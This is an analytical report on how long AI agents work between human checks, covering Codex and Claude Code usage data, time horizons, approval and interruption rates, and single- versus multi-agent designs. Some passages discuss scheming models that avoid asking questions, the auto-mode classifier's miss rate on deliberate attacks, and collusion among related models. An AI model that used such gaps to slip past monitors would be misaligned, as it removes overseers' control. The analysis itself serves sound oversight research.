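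The one-hour figures provide a test of this explanation. If all users behave alike and large requests arrive at random, the average number of large requests per user is approximately −ln(1 − share). That average rises about 14-fold for eight-hour requests, from 0.021 to 0.296, but only about 2.8-fold for one-hour requests, from 0.44 to 1.21. If people had just sent more requests of the same kind, both would have grown by the same factor. On these assumptions, the mix shifted toward larger requests, with the fraction of one-hour requests that also qualified as eight-hour requests rising from about 5% to about 24%.

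Users differ in how many requests they send, which weakens the test. If most people send only a few requests and a minority send hundreds, the one-hour share will level off early, because the heavy users have all passed that threshold and the light users seldom will. If the gap between light and heavy users is wide enough, request volume alone could produce both results, but requests per user would have had to grow many times over in five months. Such growth is less likely because weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between January and June, and new users probably send fewer requests than established ones.

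The increase therefore probably reflects both heavier use and larger jobs. OpenAI attributes it to users moving from short interactions to harder tasks as Codex got better at long, independent work. That may well be right, but the published share isn't enough to determine how much of the rise this shift explains. The monthly share of all requests that exceed eight hours would give a much better estimate.

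In May 2026, the first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be worth over an hour of work. People seem to hand over the whole job first, then give it a good deal of attention, asking for corrections and additions. In a modular arrangement run by a person, that person would keep the overall goal and give the agent one small piece at a time, so the first request would be about as small as the later ones.

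These large requests are compatible with the short turns in Claude Code. Agents often work several times faster than people, so a job that would take a person eight hours might take an agent one or two. And if only one request in a few hundred is that large, these requests would hardly change the median turn length.

### How often agents finish real research tasks

Long requests are evidence of long work only if agents complete them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an agent as a classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at tasks from OpenAI's own researchers, and to group those tasks by estimated human time. Success rates generally rose between January and July. The analysis excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

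OpenAI updated the figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

METR's formula converts these percentages into rough time horizons. The calculation below uses the geometric midpoint of each band as the length of every task in it, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

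| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are very approximate because each month has only two bands. The 80% values are less reliable than the 50% values because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. The implied 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents seem to have become much more likely to complete a hard task occasionally, but not much more dependable on easier ones.

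OpenAI cautions that the trend may also reflect changes in which tasks researchers assign to agents. The success rates would understate the improvement if researchers responded to better models by assigning harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents fail at and kept those for themselves.

How often agents succeed without help depends on the kind of work as well as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, they did so on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Watching a training run takes a long time but little planning, so some of the longest agent run times may come from work that is little like what a unified agent would do to pursue a difficult goal.

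OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on half-day tasks, because the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. The success rate is more useful to a customer deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a job.

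### Do benchmarks overstate the horizon thirtyfold?

Three days after OpenAI's update, Naam quantified his criticism of benchmark-based charts, using OpenAI's internal data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons benchmarks predict for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, predicts horizons 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

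Naam also estimates that if the benchmark trend applied to real work, the best models on 1 September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, so Naam's reading of the OpenAI data appears sound.

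The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is less secure because the 26.7 hours is a projection. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. METR's own results seem to be much lower. Its reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, or 40 hours, at 50% success. If Astra's curve is as steep as that of Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is about four hours, or about 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That is far below 133 times and also below 33 times.

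The gap is similar at 50% success, where forty hours is about 18 times the two and a quarter hours that OpenAI's October figures imply. Researchers there presumably used several models that month, some weaker than Astra, so the ratio for a single model could be smaller. A large gap remains after these corrections, but the two sets of tasks may not measure the same thing.

METR and OpenAI probably measure human time differently. METR's times come from people new to the project. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take, and for a task inside OpenAI's own code, the natural person to imagine is a researcher who already knows that code. A newcomer would need longer. If the newcomer took three times as long, a two-hour OpenAI task would be a six-hour task on METR's scale, and the 18-fold gap would shrink to sixfold. The factor of three is only an illustration, but a correction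 in this direction seems very likely.

METR and OpenAI also define success differently. A METR agent passes if a program accepts its result, while OpenAI's figure counts only successes in which no person intervened. People interrupt agents for many reasons besides failure, such as impatience or a change of mind, and an interrupted task doesn't count even if the agent would have finished it. Some tasks that researchers hand over may also have no solution, which Naam lists among the objections he has received. A researcher can ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, whereas someone has normally completed a METR task or at least checked that it makes sense.

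METR also selects tasks differently from researchers at OpenAI, though the effect on the comparison is harder to predict. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. The OpenAI researchers give agents whatever work needs doing and seems worth a try.

Some of the gap almost certainly remains after all these adjustments, and here Naam has a good point. Real research work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messy work. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a tenfold difference between its tasks and OpenAI's would not contradict its results. It would mean that a forecaster can't apply the headline horizon to a particular organisation's work.

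Naam also claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The table supports him at 80% success, where the horizon barely changed between March and October. The difference in pace is modest at 50% success, where the horizon doubled every five months inside OpenAI and about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. His criticism therefore matters less for predicting when agents will be able to do week-long research jobs than for predicting when people will be comfortable leaving them to do those jobs alone. The second question matters more for deployment, since a firm that expects half its jobs to fail will usually keep a person nearby.

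The evidence covers only two companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of the same detail and quality. An outside review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), only partly filled the gap. The evaluators saw internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

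Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work in November, and none met the standard for an employee. This trial avoids some of the problems of comparing hours, but it reflects the needs of a single research group. Its standard is also stricter than completing the task, and a firm might use work that falls short of it as a first draft. Still, like OpenAI's figures, the trial suggests that current agents can take on real work of substantial length, but that the people who assigned it usually have to do more work before they can use the result.

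According to OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the preceding six months.

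## How far does an agent go before a person checks its work?

People intervened in more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, but that figure doesn't measure how much the agents did between interventions. About two-thirds of the systems that organisations had built and deployed by late 2025 ran ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. People let coding agents run for longer, especially once they have some experience with them. Since August 2026, a classifier rather than the user has approved Claude Code's actions by default on Anthropic's individual and team plans, so many steps no longer wait for a person's approval.

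### Counting steps and checkpoints

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens three files, edits one, runs the tests, finds that a test still fails, edits the file again, reruns the tests and reports success. A "step" in this task could mean one tool call, such as opening a file, or one model response, which may request several tool calls at once. It could also mean one stage of a workflow, such as "fix the bug", followed by "write the release note".

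| What counts as a step | Steps in this job |
|---|---|
| Tool call | 7 |
| Model response (reading, first edit and test, second edit and test, report) | 4 |
| Workflow stage | 1 |

The number of human checkpoints also depends on what counts as one. A person might approve a single command, approve a plan, answer the agent's question or interrupt its work. Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Under that setting, the programmer would see four prompts, and the agent would never make more than three tool calls without one. With the prompts switched off, the same agent doing the same job would make all seven calls unchecked.

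A person who reviews finished work, such as new code before it goes into the product, can reject a bad fix but can't stop a harmful command that the agent ran an hour earlier. An agent can therefore take hundreds of steps alone even in a system with strict final review.

### What organisations had deployed by late 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how organisations build agents for real users. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 of these that answered the question about steps, 68% described systems that ran at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% described systems that ran fewer than five.

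The paper's main text doesn't define a step, and it gives the upper threshold as "at most 10" in some places and "fewer than 10" in others. If some respondents counted tool calls and others counted workflow stages, two systems with the same answer could differ greatly in how much they did alone. The sample is also only 60 systems, so even if it were random, the 95% margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points.

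The interviews support the general result. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and identifies risks, in that order. It can make its own choices only within each subtask. Just one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

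Some of the workflows had more than 20 subtasks. If no person checks the work until the end, such a workflow could have a high step count even though fixed software decides the order of the steps and each component does only a small job.

The teams said reliability was their main development problem, and they dealt with it by restricting what agents could do. One company's agents can read its live systems and write bug reports but can't change anything. Teams also limited the number of steps because problems were complex, agents' plans varied from one run to the next, and more steps take longer. Systems that serve outside customers had especially tight restrictions, including mandatory human approval at critical points.

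Better models should weaken some of these reasons. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer checks, and one that plans consistently is easier to leave alone. But the teams also said that much of their work has no quick test of success, a problem that better models may not solve. A coding agent can compile its program and run the tests, but a mistake by an agent that handles insurance may come to light only later, as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. If this is the main obstacle, the number of steps between checks could grow quickly in software and slowly elsewhere.

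Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle. They also found that research prototypes ran many more steps than deployed systems, which they interpret as teams exploring autonomy first and reducing it when real users arrive. But the same difference would appear if newer projects were more autonomous and hadn't been deployed yet. Following the same projects from prototype to release would separate the two explanations, which a single survey can't do.

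The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited respondents through their professional networks and events for people who build agents, many of them connected to the University of California, Berkeley. They describe the result as a picture of the leading edge rather than of all agent development. The survey counts each system once, regardless of how much it is used. Of the deployed systems, 43% served hundreds of users and 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million a day, so 68% of systems could account for far more or far less than 68% of the work.

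The survey closed in October 2025, and the interviewed teams named models including o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. Current models have far longer time horizons. The 68% figure is best treated as a baseline for a later survey that repeats the question and preferably defines a step.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic's February 2026 study, the source of the Claude Code turn times, also examined how people supervise the agent. The following figures come from jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an unofficial summary of the study. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 or more used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

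The two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because the agent already stops and waits, while someone who has switched the prompts off can only watch and step in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic interprets the figures this way, as a change of strategy. Even the experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

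Growing trust may not explain the whole rise in auto-approval. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some people may have changed the setting to match a preference they already had. New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. According to Anthropic's notes on the data, the approval curve covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared about five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start. Tracking the same users' settings over time would show how much individuals change.

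### Does watching mean less oversight?

By the number of human checkpoints, switching from approval to watching is clearly a large reduction in oversight. By the number of times a person actually stops the agent, it may not be. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which means that they rejected 3%. If a turn contains k prompts and users reject each one independently, then

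P(at least one rejection in a turn) = 1 − 0.97^k

A typical instruction in Claude Code sets off about ten actions. If three of them need permission and users approve 97% of requests, about 9% of turns will include a rejection, which matches the rate at which experienced users interrupt. If all ten need permission, about 26% will. Rejections probably cluster in certain turns, which would lower both percentages, and the 97% approval rate comes from a later period than the interruption rate. The calculation shows only that watching the agent and interrupting it could produce about as many interventions as approving actions individually, or far fewer, depending on how many actions need permission.

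Most approvals may also involve very little checking. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the tester saw a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command in place of a normal permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

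These testers had no code of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than an engineer with access to a company's live database. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. But the testers' lack of personal risk doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, since it was the same at the start. A measure that counts every click as a human check will overstate how much oversight an agent receives, especially late in a long session.

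People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. One plan review may therefore provide more oversight than dozens of command approvals, although it would count for far less in a simple tally of checkpoints.

Agents also create checkpoints by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather diagnostic information (21%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions) or because the agent seemed slow or stuck (17%). Few of these reasons involve catching harmful behavior.

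An agent's questions are useful when it is uncertain and wants to do what the user intended. They offer little protection against scheming, because a model hiding its aims could choose not to ask when it mattered. For the argument about scheming, checks the agent can't avoid matter more than checks it chooses to request.

Human oversight was also less common on complex tasks. The Decoder reports that, among tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, 87% of those on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

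In the API figures, unlike in most published figures, more difficult work has fewer human checks. This evidence is indirect. Complex tasks may contain too many steps for anyone to approve each one, and "some form of oversight" could mean anything from careful review to a reflexive click. The figures also don't show whether the unsupervised calls came in long unbroken runs.

### Who makes the decisions

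A person can leave an agent alone for a hundred actions and still control what it is trying to achieve. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions measured this control more directly. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (such as which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (such as which files to change), and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Anthropic found that, on average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

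How far the agent went was related to who made the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions. This twofold difference is smaller than one might expect, which suggests that the number of actions is a rather imprecise measure of who is in charge.

Agents also took more actions per instruction when the user had more expertise, typically about five for novices and about 12 for experts. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, the number of actions rose by 9% with each of the four steps from novice to expert. That compounds to about 41%, far less than the raw difference of 140%, so much of the raw gap seems to come from what experts work on and which models they use. The remaining gap still suggests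 that long unsupervised stretches are not mainly a sign of careless users.

The decision shares appear to count the choice of a file name and the choice of a database equally, as one execution decision each. The study also covers only interactive sessions, although Anthropic says that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. When an agent runs on a schedule with nobody present, a person might make one planning decision and none of the rest, so leaving such runs out will tend to make people look more involved than they are.

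People may also hand over more of the planning as models get better at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment using difficult points in real research sessions where someone had to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A fall in people's 70% share of planning decisions over the next year or two would be stronger evidence of a shift toward unified agents than another rise in actions per instruction.

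### Measures for a whole company

Two AI developers, one of them Anthropic, have published figures on human involvement in their own work. Campbell (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and a Chinese financial news report by 杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, gives the details. Anthropic adapted a scale of research automation from Epoch AI. At the level "AI leads", a person can give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work. Claude had reached that level in about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

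A scale with only a few levels can exaggerate the speed of a change such as this rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. If most work in February was just below the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it into "leads". Progress could also look slow while work improves within a level. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, so a systematic error in how Claude judges its own contribution would also affect the result.

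"AI leads" includes human supervision by definition, but the definition doesn't specify how often the supervisor checks the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August, and it analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. At five seconds per decision, reviewing them all would take over 5,000 people working eight hours a day, every day of the month, so people at Anthropic can't be approving most of them one by one. An automated monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. People presumably supervise goals, results and problems that someone notices.

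The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Google's 12% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents are twice as independent. A change that an engineer redirected once would fall within Google's other 88%, but the same work could count as led by AI on Anthropic's scale. The 12% is also consistent with Anthropic's finding that no work was fully autonomous. A code change can be as small as updating a library's version number, and an agent may well finish one alone without being able to run any area of research. Google's 88% could also fall without a shift toward unified agents, for example if a modular pipeline made thousands of routine updates without human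 help.

Final review seems to be limiting how much software firms ship with coding agents. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software firms shipped. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French site Developpez.com about what appears to be the same study, says that review times rose by 49% and requests for review nearly doubled. People still check the work at these firms, but the backlog gives the firms a strong reason to let software do more of the checking.

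### When another model does the approving

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user had set another default. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Auto mode replaces manual approval of each tool call with a classifier, which tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

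Many users had already stopped approving actions. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Auto mode adds a check for these users, but it replaces a human check with a machine one for anyone who used to read every prompt.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers blocked 13.6% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that a person had approved, and the reverse happened six times. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. That comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways, and because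 flagged sessions aren't typical.

Results from deliberate attacks are less reassuring. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, cutting its miss rate from 12% to 7%. If the classifier judged each action independently, an agent that tried three such actions in a row would still have about a 20% chance (1 − 0.93³) of getting at least one through before manual approval returned. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic stresses that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But the scheming argument is about a model that does attempt such attacks, so the miss rate on deliberate attacks is the relevant figure.

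The classifier also checks for less than a careful human reviewer would. It could miss a subtle security flaw in a file that the user asked Claude to edit, because the flaw might not look irreversible, destructive or external. Such flaws are one of the kinds of damage that Ruan and colleagues tested for. Drexler's warning that similar components can collude more easily would also apply if the approving model were closely related to the agent's model.

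The new default creates a break in the data on steps between human checks. The number of actions that Claude Code takes without human approval should have jumped in August even if users' tasks, habits and trust stayed the same. The auto-approval rate is also much less informative, because it now largely reflects Anthropic's choice of default rather than users' own choices. Counting the classifier as a checkpoint would instead understate how long agents work without human checks, since an agent that worked all night with nobody watching would appear to have been checked at every step.

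Checks by people and checks by machines need separate counts, with the machine's catch rate reported beside its count. Counts of rejected plans and interruptions are better for comparing periods before and after August 2026, because a person still has to decide to reject a plan or interrupt the agent.

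## Is a long job done by one agent or split among many?

An agent that takes hundreds of steps without a human check may do all the work itself or pass most of it to other agents. A system with many agents can still be unified if one agent holds the whole goal. Makers of coding agents have recently been adding helper agents to a lead agent of this kind. Fixed workflows were still the norm, though, among the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied in late 2025. OpenAI has published data on how many agents people run at once and for how long, but not on which of those agents work toward the same goal.

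### Four ways to organise the same job

Suppose a company wants to move its billing program to a new payment provider, which means changing 40 files.

Its developers could build a fixed workflow in which ordinary software sends each file to a model with an instruction to rewrite the payment code, sends the result to another model call for checking, and records which files have passed. No model call receives the overall goal, which exists only in the developers' design.

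The company could instead give the whole job to one agent in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one where a single model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequence. Each step can use the history of earlier steps, as far as it fits in the model's context, the text it can take in at once.

A lead agent could also divide the job among subagents. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which the lead agent keeps the overall state of the work and sends each subagent a brief with a limited objective, the relevant evidence and any open constraints. The subagent works in a separate context and returns a report, so most of what it read never reaches the lead agent. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's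 guidance, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000.

Finally, an engineer could open several agents side by side, give each a few files and a small goal, and combine the results. Only the engineer would keep track of the overall goal.

| Arrangement | Who holds the overall goal | Where the working state is | Unified as a whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
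| Fixed workflow | The developers | In the software and its database | No |
| One agent in a loop | The agent | In its context and files | Yes |
| Lead agent with subagents | The lead agent | Mostly with the lead agent, with details left in the subagents' contexts | Yes, if the lead agent keeps the plan and the results |
| Separate agents run by a person | The person | Spread across the agents and the person's own notes | No, though each agent may be unified on its own job |

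The label "multi-agent" is commonly used for both teams with a lead agent and leaderless groups whose members exchange messages until they agree. In a leaderless group, every agent may know the goal, but none holds the full state. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, suggests separating how far a single agent goes alone from how many agents run and who coordinates them. He also describes a failure he calls "fleet cosplay", in which dozens of agents run in parallel while a person still works out by hand which jobs must wait for others. An outside observer could easily mistake this for an automated team.

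### How many agents people run at once

In OpenAI's study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues counted how many agents each user ran at once during the week before 11 June 2026. Outside OpenAI, 67.4% of users on organisational accounts and 63.9% of those on individual accounts never ran more than one at a time, and most of the rest ran at most two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point that week.

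These figures record each user's peak for the week, and a brief overlap is enough to count. Two turns are simultaneous if they belong to different threads, which are separate workspaces within Codex, and overlap for more than 30 seconds. The 28.6% would include an employee who ran five agents together for one minute on Tuesday and a single agent for the rest of the week. About two-thirds of outside users had no simultaneous turns all week, and the low threshold makes that result more convincing. But some of them may have sent only one request, so the share of *work* done in parallel could be much higher than the share of users suggests.

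The outside figures also contrast with how practitioners talk. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani (2026) told a conference of programmers in March that they used to pair with one AI and now manage a team. Three months later, that description fit OpenAI's staff far better than its customers.

Running several threads isn't evidence of unified agents. Johnston and colleagues interpret the pattern inside OpenAI as people overseeing a team, the last arrangement in the table. The study compares only turns in different threads, so a lead agent that directs ten subagents within one thread might count as a single agent.

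### What 71 hours of agent work in a day can mean

The same study added up the run times of all of a user's agents. On 11 June the total for the median active OpenAI employee was 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile it was about 71 hours a day, nearly 88% more than on 7 April. Totals outside OpenAI were much lower, but at the 99th percentile they had grown by roughly 25% on organisational accounts and 50% on individual ones.

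A total of 71 agent-hours in a day could come from three agents that run nearly all day, each perhaps pursuing one goal, or from 142 half-hour jobs. In both cases, an average of about three agents are running at any moment, so we can't tell them apart from the total.

Measuring peak concurrency would help a little. If someone ran all 142 jobs within an eight-hour working day, about nine would have to run at once (71 ÷ 8 ≈ 8.9). But if the same jobs were spread over 24 hours, only three would have to run at once.

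Under the counting rules, a turn counts in full toward the day it starts, so one turn lasting almost three days would also put 71 hours on a single date. The total includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, so an agent waiting 25 minutes for a slow test adds 25 minutes. It excludes non-interactive turns, such as those in a batch script. Many fixed workflows run this way, so they could become more common without affecting the total.

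OpenAI could resolve most of this by publishing how much of the 71 hours came from turns longer than, say, four hours. Even then, several agents might have shared the work within a long turn. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by the developer account rulestack, describes a single prompt in November 2026 that kept Claude Code running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, about two-thirds of the total, but a log of turn lengths would show one agent working for most of a day.

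### What builders are choosing

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has publicly changed its position. In mid-2025 it argued against building multi-agent systems. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) summarises a session that September in which co-founder Walden Yan argued that splitting a task among agents loses important information, as in a game of telephone. By April 2026 the company held that a narrower class of these systems works, provided that only one agent makes changes and the others advise.

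ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) explains that each edit to a program involves unstated decisions about style and unusual cases, and these decisions can conflict when several agents write at once. Giving review to a separate agent is safer. At Cognition, one agent writes code and another reviews it without seeing the first agent's history. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on, so one agent still keeps track of the goal. Cognition doesn't compare this setup with an agent that reviews its own work, so it is hard to say how much the separate reviewer adds.

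For larger jobs, such as a week of work on one feature, a manager Devin divides the task among child Devins and combines their results. The children work in parallel on separate virtual machines, which seems to loosen the rule about a single writer, but one agent still holds the plan. Cognition dismisses leaderless swarms as "mostly a distraction".

Anthropic adopted the lead-agent arrangement earlier, for a research tool it described in June 2025. After reading the description, the programmer Simon Willison, who had been sceptical of such systems, wrote that he was now "sold" on them (Willison 2025). But Anthropic hasn't treated splitting as always right, and its *Building agents*, from October 2026, is about when to fold subagents back into the main agent's loop.

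Developers have also started to train models for this kind of teamwork, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted. The clearest published example is Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for its lead agent as

reward = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

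where r_perf depends on the result of the whole task, r_parallel rewards a real gain in speed over working in sequence, and r_finish rewards getting every subagent to complete its job. The developers shrink λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. By the end only the result counts, so the lead agent gains nothing by starting pointless helpers.

Kimi's developers kept the subagents fixed while training the lead agent. Wu and colleagues train both together, and a subagent's reward depends partly on whether the team's final answer is correct. A separate judge rates each report, so that a useful report doesn't lose credit when the team fails and a misleading one doesn't gain credit when the team succeeds. This training is a sensible way to get better reports, but it weakens the protection that Drexler expected from components with narrow tasks of their own, because part of each subagent's reward comes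 from the larger goal even though its brief mentions only a small piece.

The evidence for fixed workflows and smaller models is older or narrower. Pan and colleagues found builders using structured workflows, which were one way to get reliability from system design rather than from better algorithms, but the interviews predate Cognition's change of view. Small specialised models have a clear place in some jobs. Cognition says its bug-detection model matches Claude Opus 4.6 on its internal tests and runs about ten times as fast.

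Small models have done worse when put in charge of a job. Cognition tried letting a small, fast model do the work and consult a larger one when it got stuck. The first attempt disappointed because the small model was bad at deciding when to ask for help and what to ask. A later small model did better, but still not well enough for the company. The approach worked when both models were strong, which removes much of the saving. Small models therefore seem easiest to use when fixed software or a strong lead agent decides when to call them.

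### When splitting helps

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison, testing single agents against four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with nine models and matched computing budgets. On a financial analysis benchmark, a team with a lead agent averaged 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 56.8%. A team with a lead agent scored 28.2%, and agents working without any communication scored 17.0%.

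The run records help explain the difference. A financial question may require news reports, company filings and market data, which several agents can collect at once. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the item. A team divided the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the first two jobs were unnecessary, and used its budget on messages.

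Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If so, as models improve, teams should raise quality on fewer and fewer jobs. But the rule is shaky because, as Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, the statistical effect behind it is not significant under a stricter correction in the original study.

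They then tested the rule on simulated customer service, where a team of three agents scored 28 percentage points below a single agent on average. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team was handicapped because its planning agent couldn't see the tool descriptions, so the result is stronger evidence against that design than against teams in general.

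*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) is the most relevant test for current coding products. It had agents build entire programs from specifications. On randomly drawn tasks, parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only one to five percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. They helped more on hard tasks, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence that told a single agent to start by examining the reference program recovered most of that benefit cheaply. The benefit also shrank with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks more of its own work.

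Anthropic reported in 2025, according to Constellation Research, that agents use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines a setup in which token use grows with the square of team size, so doubling the number of agents quadruples token use. Performance in that setup peaks and then declines as the team grows.

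The best engineering reason to split a job is limited context. Models make worse decisions as their context fills up, and subagents keep the clutter of a long search away from the lead agent. A single agent can get some of this benefit by periodically restarting with an empty conversation. In Zhang's longer runs, an agent that did this made faster early progress than one that continued the old conversation. One agent can also replace some specialists. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that a single agent with a library of skills, meaning reusable instructions for particular jobs, can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens. This stops working well when the library gets too large, especially if many of the skills are similar.

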